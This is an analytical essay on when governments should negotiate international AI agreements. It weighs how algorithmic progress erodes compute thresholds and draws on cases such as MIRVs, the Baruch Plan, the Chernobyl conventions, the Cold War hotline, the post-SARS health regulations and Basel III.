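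The two ends of the range measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models built from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, got 60 by weighting some levels of ability more than others. The median was 16, and his own estimate for the following year was 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

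The last column of this table starts from 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and Barnett's draft agreement would ban training.

| Source of the estimate | Fall per year | Over 2½ years | Over 4 years | Threshold after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's low end | 3-fold | 16-fold | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 316-fold | 10,000-fold | 10²⁰ |
| MIRI, estimate for the next year | 20-fold | 1,800-fold | 160,000-fold | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
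| Barnett's high end | 60-fold | 28,000-fold | 13 million-fold | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

Even at the low end, the ban would extend almost to 10²² operations, the level below which anyone may train a model without permission under the draft. Governments would have to monitor smaller computers and interfere with more ordinary research, so the agreement would cost more and offend more people.

At the high end, a single modern AI chip could do the whole training run in about three minutes. It is hard to believe that anyone will train a model as capable as today's that way by 2030, so the factor of 60 is better read as describing two unusual years. The factor is also uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports yearly falls ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of ability, and the figures for some levels rest on two or three models. One reader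 objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had driven the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable.

The arithmetic also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements from small language models, separately and together, and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Adding estimates from other research, they concluded that the improvements made from 2012 to 2023 reduced the compute needed for small runs less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold reduction that Ho and colleagues had estimated overall. Much of the difference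 came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. It needed 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

A hundredfold saving over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall only about fivefold during a four-year negotiation. The figure for a threshold of 10²⁴ is probably higher, because Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models trained with far less compute, and Epoch AI notes that they mostly left out gains from better data and later stages of training. Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers facing a lasting limit on compute might work on algorithms suited to small runs, as university laboratories already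 do to some extent.

Algorithms could improve just as fast while governments carry out an agreement as while they negotiate it. Signing early therefore protects the threshold only if the agreement also slows research, and Barnett accepts that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. If the threshold erodes more slowly, negotiators can cope by agreeing on a procedure for lowering it instead of a fixed number, as Miotti and Wasil did with their yearly review.

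### Multiple-warhead missiles

The superpowers may have lost a chance to limit a new weapon around 1970 because they delayed. They were developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. SALT I limited launchers but not MIRVs.

Timing mattered because a ban would be harder to verify once testing was finished. American officials expected satellites and radar to detect flight tests, so a ban on testing would need no inspectors. After a country had finished testing, outsiders could not tell how many warheads each of its missiles carried. A ban on deployment would then require missile inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections.

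The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. The invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from opening talks that autumn. President Nixon's administration then took until November 1969 to start exploratory talks, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history drawn from American archives. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests on its land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970, after about two years, which was less time than the SALT I negotiations took.

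Many people in Washington saw the deadline coming. Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon in April 1969 to propose a moratorium on testing. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings that summer, and its report has a section on the "point of no return". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defenses, but Nixon forbade him to propose it.

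In April 1970 the United States offered a ban on testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil, that still allowed production. The Soviet Union, which had not yet begun testing, offered a ban on production and deployment, without inspections, that still allowed testing. Each side left out the activity it most needed. According to Kieninger, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger chose the American terms so that Moscow would refuse them and Congress would be satisfied.

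The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them the next year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* cites estimates that Soviet land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads in 1975 and 5,630 in 1980. Negotiators stopped discussing a ban, and in November 1974 the two leaders provisionally agreed that each side could have 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. Potter (1977) observed that both critics and supporters of the American position saw poor prospects for a ban, since both countries now had large MIRV forces and were unlikely to let inspectors examine them.

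Whether Moscow would have accepted a ban in 1969 is less clear. The best evidence that it would have is an interview with a member of the American delegation, held by the broadcaster WGBH. He recalled senior Soviet officials telling him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. But this is his later memory of what officials believed their leaders would have done. He also said that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to the American offer, and that Washington refused.

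There is also evidence on the other side. Soviet delegates did not raise MIRVs in the exploratory talks, and their later offer would not have restricted testing. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) gives the Nixon administration's case that the Soviet Union had in effect rejected limits. Kissinger wrote in 1983 that Moscow had ignored American hints. Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls his account "a bit disingenuous" and quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered that the Americans made little effort to discuss MIRVs because theirs were ready to deploy. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviets had sought a ban in 1969 and the United States had refused, which is more than the records show. Kieninger regards the American decision as a mistake but concludes that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's proposal.

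Nixon would also have had to overrule his military chiefs, who opposed a moratorium. Krepon (2016) quotes a retrospective judgment that the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision of SALT I, but that it is doubtful Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow.

The records support a narrower claim, that governments could have verified a ban on MIRVs fairly easily until about 1970 but not afterwards. Slow talks were only part of the reason they missed the chance. The American government also wanted MIRVs and used the time to finish them. Starting AI talks early might achieve just as little if the leading country wanted to complete a system before accepting limits on it.

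The loss also did less damage than Americans feared, and it was partly reversed. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* estimates that Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20 percent of America's main land-based missile silos at any time in the 1970s. Inspectors did eventually count the warheads on missiles under START I. The Obama administration cut American land-based missiles to one warhead each (Peterson 2016, *The Second Coming of MIRVs*), but this came more than forty years after the tests, and Russia kept its MIRVs.

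### Irreversible choices

Economists have a general account of why a choice that cannot be undone deserves extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out for the case of developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

In an example with invented numbers, developed land is worth 10 in each of two periods. Wild land is worth 8 in the first period and either 2 or 16 in the second, with equal chances, and nobody will know which until then. Developing at once is worth 20, and keeping the land wild throughout is worth 17 on average. But an owner who waits can develop the land later if wild land turns out to be worth 2, and leave it wild if the value is 16. Waiting is therefore worth 8 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 21, more than developing at once. If the owner had to choose the second period's use in advance, waiting would be worth at most 18. The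 freedom to decide later adds the remaining 3, which is its option value.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for measures such as Barnett's. They are worth taking if

cost < p × q × V

where p is the chance that governments will later want to restrain AI, q is how much the measures raise the chance that they still can, and V is the benefit of restraint if they want it. If p is 10 percent, q is 20 percent and V is 100, the measures are worth up to 2. They are worth nothing if no discovery could persuade governments to restrain AI, or if the option would survive without them.

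Option value doesn't always favor a treaty, because a permanent ban may also be hard to undo. This is one reason some people would rather wait. Option value most clearly favors steps that leave both restraint and further development possible, such as keeping track of chips.

Unlike Arrow and Fisher's landowner, governments have rivals, and they can use a delay to strengthen their bargaining positions. Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole analyzed this in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011). In their model, countries expect to negotiate a binding climate treaty later and choose their policies in the meantime. A country that invests little in clean technology will pollute more if the talks fail. That makes failure worse for its neighbors, so the country can demand more from them. Countries therefore clean up too little before the talks, and because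 they cannot quickly replace what they have built, emissions stay too high even after they agree.

To see why each country does this, suppose two countries will share the gains from a treaty equally, measured from what each would have if talks failed. Before the talks, either can build a dirty power plant at a cost of 1. The plant will do 10 of damage to the neighbor if the talks fail, and 2 of damage, shared equally, if they succeed. A country that builds alone gains 5 from its neighbor's weaker bargaining position, pays 1 for the plant and bears 1 of the remaining damage, which leaves it 3 ahead. Its neighbor loses 6, so if both build, each loses 3.

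Something similar happened before SALT I. In January 1967 President Johnson proposed talks on strategic arms, but according to Kieninger, Soviet leaders wanted to wait until they had caught up. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers for long-range land-based missiles by mid-1968, when the United States would have 1,054. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 of these launchers and the United States 1,054.

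Barnett warns that states expecting an AI ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Announcing talks could therefore speed up the buildup they are meant to limit, unless governments also agree on an interim freeze. The effect is probably small for now, since few governments expect a binding limit on training and companies have commercial reasons to buy chips anyway.

### Where the argument is weak

Nobody knows when the options will close. Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognize one only after passing it. Even for the compute threshold, the range of dates is wide. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall 100-fold to reach the draft's lower level of 10²². If it fell at the rates in Epoch AI's interval, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, that would take from 14 months to more than six and a half years.

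Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they can't tell when the deadline is. This argument is persuasive for precautions that demand little, but less so for burdensome ones, because a warning without a date could justify them in any year. Opponents of MIRVs, by contrast, could point to a schedule of tests.

Delay can also open options. Satellites made SALT I possible, and START I included inspections that American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on in 1970. Political conditions can also improve. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it was behind. The Soviet Union accepted limits only after it had caught up, so its buildup probably made an agreement possible, though on worse terms for the United States.

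Some of the best ways to verify an AI agreement may not exist yet, so Barnett wants governments to fund research on them. Postponing this research would do more harm than postponing a signature, because some tools will work only in chips made after the tools are ready, and governments will have to find every chip sold before then by other means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, inspectors will have to monitor a growing amount of computing power, unless they monitor a large amount from the start.

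The argument also applies mainly to limits on training, which lose the most from delay. Barnett says that close monitoring of training may be of little use to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. An arrangement to report AI incidents doesn't depend on where the chips are, and better algorithms won't make a hotline harder to set up. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on a compute threshold either, although Allen's point applies to it, because armed forces tend to defend systems they already rely on. Delay would make shared testing somewhat harder, since governments would need access to more developers as the technology spreads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the training limit they propose does not yet exist.

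## What can be gained by waiting

A limit on training would lose the most from delay, but governments do not yet want one, and starting talks sooner would not by itself change that. Some writers therefore think governments should put off ambitious agreements until they have a stronger reason to cooperate. Others would wait because nobody knows enough about AI to write good rules.

### Governments without a reason to sign

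*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, by the policy writer Leicht, argues that meaningful agreements are nearly impossible before the most powerful AI systems arrive. The United States builds most of the leading models and controls much of the chip supply, so it can regulate them at home and needs little from other countries. A plan led by China would probably fail without American support, because countries that joined it would risk their access to American chips and models. Smaller powers have little to bargain with. Verification would also be difficult because inspectors might need access to model weights, training methods or records of computing power, which the American and Chinese governments increasingly guard as strategic secrets.

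Leicht also expects governments to change their minds about AI while they negotiate, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials had treated AI as a consumer regulation issue, but it became an economic policy issue and partly a security issue. As AI grew more important to voters, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. These politicians had little reason to keep compromises that others had reached with different priorities, and the law almost failed.

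As a rough calculation, suppose that each year there is a 40 percent chance that a government whose participation is essential rethinks AI so thoroughly that negotiators have to start again. Talks lasting two and a half years, the typical length for arms control, would have a 28 percent chance of finishing without a restart, compared with 77 percent for talks lasting six months.

That favors short talks on narrow subjects, but it favors waiting only if governments' views eventually settle. Leicht accepts that anyone who waits for a clear picture may be far too late. The AI Act is an imperfect warning, since the EU still adopted it in 2024, with added rules for general-purpose models. But EU governments could pass it by a qualified majority, whereas a treaty that needs every major power's consent would be more fragile.

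Leicht concludes that most agreements on AI will be narrow reactions to events, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. He wants researchers to write short proposals that leaders can adopt in part, and to brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. His best example is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It was narrow, but it came almost twenty months after an interim accord and more than a decade after European governments began talks with Iran. It relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which governments had founded in 1957. An agreement that reacts to events may therefore need an institution that governments built long before it.

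Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no current path to global oversight of AI either. He thinks the United States should put its main effort into domestic rules that other countries could copy, though he does not oppose diplomacy. If a brief opening for cooperation came, American negotiators could offer methods that already worked. He proposes that government license private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive protection from some lawsuits. He expects these bodies to operate across borders more easily than governments do.

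The history of ozone regulation gives Ball some support, because the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. But domestic rules can also hinder international cooperation. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely stopped American officials from sharing nuclear weapons research with Britain, their wartime partner, for more than a decade. And once each government has its own system, it has a reason to hold out for the version of the agreement it prefers, which lengthens the talks in Fearon's model.

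### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting also gives governments time to learn what to regulate. Ball points out that lawmakers wrote many thresholds for AI models before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to improve models' reasoning. Those thresholds would have missed the resulting models, which were plainly among the most advanced. Negotiators who finished a treaty in 2023 could easily have made the same mistake.

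The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s as safe replacements for toxic refrigerants. Chemists did not identify the threat to the ozone layer until 1974, by which time refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them.

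Collingridge thought that people cannot reliably foresee harm. He therefore recommended that they prefer technologies and policies they can easily correct, and keep looking for mistakes, rather than wait. For AI, that would favor provisional rules with regular reviews over either a permanent ban or no rules.

Economists have studied the same choice between acting now and waiting for climate policy, where both emissions and spending on cutting them are hard to undo. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) report in *Learning and international environmental agreements* that this research gives no general answer even for a single decision-maker. When many governments have to agree, what they know also affects how they bargain.

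### When nobody knows where the danger lies

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people can cooperate to avoid a disaster if they do not know what will set it off. In Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided how many chips to buy.

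Eight of the ten groups that knew these rules reached the threshold. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. For another ten groups, a random draw after the purchases set the threshold between 100 and 200, and none reached it. On average, these groups proposed a higher target, 166 chips, but bought only 77. Ten groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss also failed.

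An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents to its buyer, so the buyer is 95 cents out of pocket. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The same chip is worth €1.50 to the group, so the group does best if it buys 200 chips, but no single player gains by paying for them. A narrower range makes each chip count for more. Cooperation can hold if

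width of the range ≤ loss per player / (price of a chip − return to its buyer)

which here is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip, at a net cost of 95 cents | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
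|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches it | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 (the others had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140 to 160 | 75 cents | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 50 cents | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 15 cents | 0 of 10 |

The results for the first and last rows match those of 2012, so the two studies probably share some groups.

Cooperation had already collapsed when the threshold could be about 7 percent higher or lower than expected. Researchers have proposed compute thresholds for AI that differ by a factor of ten thousand. This uncertainty is a reason to learn where the danger lies before asking governments for major sacrifices. It is also a reason to start joint research early, because a government may dismiss a rival's estimate as a bargaining tactic.

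Learning where a threshold lies may not help if the information comes too late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156. Learning the narrower range improved cooperation, though not reliably, and learning the wider range did not improve it.

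The experiments do not establish that governments should wait. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can remove most of the uncertainty about climate thresholds, so they recommend other ways of sustaining an agreement, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Even with a range of 100 chips, the formula would allow cooperation if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15. A government that thought a dangerous AI system could destroy it might therefore accept limits without knowing exactly where the danger began. But every player in the experiments knew that a threshold existed, whereas people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

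### How uncertainty can help

Knowledge can also make agreement harder by showing each government what it stands to lose. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1994 that states find it easier to agree on rules when they cannot tell who will gain from them, a condition known as the veil of uncertainty. Kolstad found the same in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, using a simple model that measured how much countries would have to pay one another to make a deal acceptable to all.

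Kolstad and Ulph contrast Young's view with that of the economist Richard Cooper, who thought countries come together only once they have resolved most of the uncertainty. Cooper drew on the history of public health. Governments first met in Paris in 1851 to agree on quarantine rules, while their doctors still disagreed about whether cholera was contagious. They did not conclude a convention with lasting effect until 1892, eight years after Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium that causes cholera. But that was their seventh conference, so they had started talking before the science was settled.

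In Kolstad and Ulph's own model, learning can do harm even when all countries gain or lose alike. Each country either pollutes or stops. Members of an agreement stop only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. The agreement is stable only if it would collapse when one member left, because otherwise each member would do better to leave and benefit from the others' efforts.

Suppose that there are 100 countries, that polluting is worth 1 to each, and that each polluter does every country damage of either 1/60 or 1/12, with equal chances. The number of members is then 1 divided by the damage, and the total gain from the agreement is

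members × (100 × damage − 1)

| When countries sign | Damage | Members | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning that damage is low | 1/60 | 60 | 40 |
| After learning that damage is high | 1/12 | 12 | 88 |
| After learning, on average | – | 36 | 64 |
| Before learning | 1/20 expected | 20 | 80 |

If countries learn how much damage pollution does before they join an agreement, more of them join on average, but the agreement achieves less because it has the fewest members when stopping pollution is most valuable. Kolstad and Ulph find that the outcome is usually even worse if countries join first and then learn the damage before deciding what to do. This resembles joining an agreement that leaves its limits to be set later.

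These results depend on the assumptions. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, found that governments that strongly dislike risk do better in most cases by learning first. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate*, consider cases where learning hurts exceptional, and show that payments from winners to losers can prevent the harm. They also cite research on trade reform that concluded, contrary to Young, that people who cannot tell whether they will gain may prefer the status quo.

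A government may also refuse an early agreement that would be better for the countries as a group. *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities* (Schmidt and Strausz, 2011) models two countries that can agree on emission cuts either before or after they invest in clean technology. Each benefits from the other's research. In one example, the first country values emission cuts 10 percent more than the average of the two, and the second values them 10 percent less. An early agreement is worth 1.21 to the first country and 0.52 to the second, while a late one is worth 0.84 and 0.64. Waiting lowers the total from 1.73 to 1.48, but the second country insists on it because it can then invest little and leave the first to pay for most of the research.

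In this example, early agreement fails once the two countries' valuations differ from the average by more than about 5 percent, and late agreement fails once they differ by more than about 17 percent. The model rules out side payments, but if they were allowed, the first country could give the second 0.2 for signing early and both would be better off. If the United States and China differ in how much they worry about AI, the less worried one may have a similar reason to delay, and the other may have to offer it something outside AI.

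### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to control nuclear weapons almost as soon as they existed. On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, an international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and send inspectors into every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

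Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs before arranging controls. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In one respect the Americans started before they knew enough. The government report behind the plan relied partly on "denaturing", which meant treating nuclear material so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, and what it said about this had to be qualified within weeks. But ignorance was not the main obstacle. That autumn the commission's scientists, including the Soviet ones, reported that they saw no technical reason why effective control should be impossible.

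Distrust explains the failure better. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would not open his country to foreign inspectors. The United States would not disarm on a Soviet promise, and it tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

The distrust was harder to overcome because one side already had the bomb. Both sides could tell whom the plan would favor, since it would have left the Soviet Union without the knowledge the Americans had gained. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Moscow before anyone used the weapon, but they refused. Nobody can know whether an earlier approach would have worked, though Stalin's spies had already told him about the American project.

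Waiting eventually made agreement possible, but on much weaker terms. The two governments limited nuclear testing in 1963 and some of their missiles in 1972, by which time they had tens of thousands of warheads between them. The failed plan probably did little harm, since both would have built bombs anyway.

### Starting research, talks and limits at different times

Governments can begin research, talks and binding limits at different times. Finus and Pintassilgo trace the international response to climate change to 1988, when governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the science. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and on numerical limits in 1997. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began joint work on detecting nuclear tests in 1976, long before the Comprehensive Test Ban talks.

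The case for waiting hardly applies to research. The models in which learning hurts assume that all countries learn together or not at all. But AI companies will keep testing their systems whatever governments do, so without joint research each government would have its own private information, which can prolong bargaining. Secrecy is an obstacle where researchers need access to the leading AI systems, but they can develop many monitoring methods without that access.

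Leicht's argument applies mainly to talks on comprehensive agreements. Talks on reporting AI incidents would require governments to reveal fewer secrets, and governments might finish them before their views changed much. Failed talks mostly waste officials' time, unless governments use them to strengthen their bargaining positions, as Beccherle and Tirole feared.

Waiting helps most with binding limits, because a badly chosen threshold is hard to correct and governments are unlikely to respect one they do not believe in. Governments could negotiate now over what evidence would trigger a limit and who would judge that evidence, then set the number later. This would let them use new knowledge, but it would also give a reluctant government a second chance to hold out. In the climate talks, the first numerical limits did not apply until 2008, twenty years after governments set up the scientific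 panel.

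## How crises have changed the speed and content of agreements

Leicht expects agreements on AI to be narrow reactions to events. Governments have reached some agreements of this kind within months, after the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986. But they have also spent five years on a pandemic treaty that they began during COVID-19, and countries still can't sign it.

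A crisis can speed up talks because states lose more while they have no agreement. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that each lose 5 units a year without an agreement take a year on average to reach one. If a crisis doubled each state's loss to 10, the average would fall to six months. If the crisis then passed before they had settled, and each came to see its loss as only 1 unit a year, they could expect to take another five years.

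*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, describes other ways a crisis changes negotiations. Authority passes temporarily to a few leaders, regulators or experts, who can bypass the people who would normally block a decision. In international talks, a government keeps its veto, but using it looks worse while the public is frightened. Negotiators have no time to start from nothing, so they use existing drafts and organizations. The old objections return once attention moves elsewhere.

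Wilkinson and colleagues add that much depends on how leaders describe the event. If leaders treat it as one country's mistake, other governments have little reason to accept new rules.

### Five months after Chernobyl

Governments had considered a treaty on nuclear accidents long before Chernobyl. In the mid-1960s, members of the IAEA worked on a draft about emergency help but decided it was unattainable, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands asked for a convention. Other members expected a binding treaty to take time, so experts wrote guidelines first. The IAEA published one set in 1984, on helping a country after an accident, and another in 1985, on which accidents to report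 and what to tell other countries.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing for almost three days, and the first sign of the accident abroad was a rise in radiation readings in Sweden. The IAEA's board began work on new agreements on 21 May, and experts met in July. On 26 September, five months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other covers how countries ask for help and give it. Ninety-four delegations accepted the texts by consensus and 50 countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention entered into force a month later and the assistance convention the following February.

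Stephen Burns, who worked on the American response to the accident, gives three reasons for this speed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018): the negotiators kept to notification and assistance, they could start from the guidelines, and they used very flexible wording. The guidelines saved them years. The conventions took four years and seven months if counted from February 1982, when the IAEA set up the expert group that wrote the guidelines.

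The negotiators put off setting safety standards for reactors, partly because the discussion could have turned into an argument about the flaws of Soviet designs. They also left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbor. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference passed that proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

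As a result, the country where an accident happens largely decides whether it matters to other countries. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay in April on a failure to realize that contamination would cross the border. The Soviet Union had even helped to write the earlier guidelines. A government could give the same excuse under the notification convention. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, called the convention "the common denominator that was achievable today".

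Governments took much longer to agree on the subjects they had postponed. They began drafting a convention on reactor safety in 1992 and adopted it in June 1994, eight years after the accident. The convention has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. By Burns's count, negotiators finished revising the two main treaties on compensation for nuclear damage 11 and 16 years after the accident. The second revision did not take effect until 2022.

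Three Mile Island had led only to guidelines, even though the same organization handled the same subject. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl spread fallout to other countries. Negotiators in 1986 also had texts to work from, and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had publicly backed stronger international arrangements. If an accident as bad as Chernobyl had happened in 1979, it might not have led to a treaty in five months.

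### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took more than 12 hours to process a message from Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). On 12 December the United States proposed a direct link between the two governments in a paper for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The Soviet Union announced on 5 April 1963 that it was ready to agree, and the two signed a memorandum on 20 June. The link was working by 30 August. The agreement was signed just over six months after the American paper and less than eight months after the end of the crisis.

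The Soviet Union had already proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to a background note published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). In 1962 both it and the United States had included better communications in plans for general disarmament that had no chance of success. The American paper of December also suggested advance notice of large military movements and an exchange of military missions. The two governments dropped everything except the hotline. The Stanley Center (2020) calls earlier attempts at arms control "discouraging and fruitless" and the hotline the first exception.

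The hotline required no inspections and limited no weapons. Each side could check the other's compliance by sending a test message. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* (2013) describes the first version as teletype machines joined by a 10,000-mile cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, later moved it to satellites, and still have it. It is the best example of an agreement that followed a crisis, was reached quickly and lasted, but neither government had to give up anything for it.

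The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed six weeks after the hotline memorandum, so the missile crisis probably helped with a harder subject too. But the treaty also built on years of earlier work and left out underground tests, the most difficult part.

### Health rules after SARS

The International Health Regulations govern what countries must report to the World Health Organization (WHO) about disease outbreaks. By the 1990s the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 1995 WHO's members decided to revise them, but eight years later they still had not agreed on a text.

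In November 2002 people in southern China began falling ill with a new lung disease, later named SARS. The International Health Regulations did not require China to report it, and China did not tell WHO until February 2003. The disease reached almost thirty countries and killed nearly 800 people before health workers contained it that July. In May 2003, during the outbreak, WHO's members set a 2005 deadline for finishing their revision of the regulations. They adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, ten years after beginning the revision and a little over two years after WHO's global alert about SARS.

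The work WHO's staff did in the slow years before SARS shaped the new regulations. They had concluded that any list of diseases would soon be out of date, so the regulations require countries to report any event that might become an international emergency. The staff had also begun to follow news reports of outbreaks instead of waiting for governments to report them, and the regulations allow WHO to act on unofficial information. Bird flu, which began killing people in Vietnam and Thailand in early 2004, probably kept governments interested in the regulations after SARS had gone.

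Negotiators included no penalties for countries that broke the rules and no money for poor countries to build laboratories. Most governments missed a 2012 deadline to have basic surveillance in place. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and during COVID-19, many governments imposed travel restrictions that WHO had advised against.

The regulations also don't clearly require countries to share virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled that dispute for pandemic influenza in 2011 but not for other diseases, and it has held up the pandemic treaty.

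### Bank capital after 2008

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The committee first proposed the rules known as Basel II in June 1999 and finished them in June 2004, after three rounds of consultation. The United States had still not fully applied Basel II when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

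A year after the collapse, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for stronger rules by the end of 2010. The committee published proposals in December 2009 and the main text of Basel III in December 2010. It went from proposal to text in one year instead of five, although its membership had grown in 2009 from 13 countries and territories to 27. The new rules raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent.

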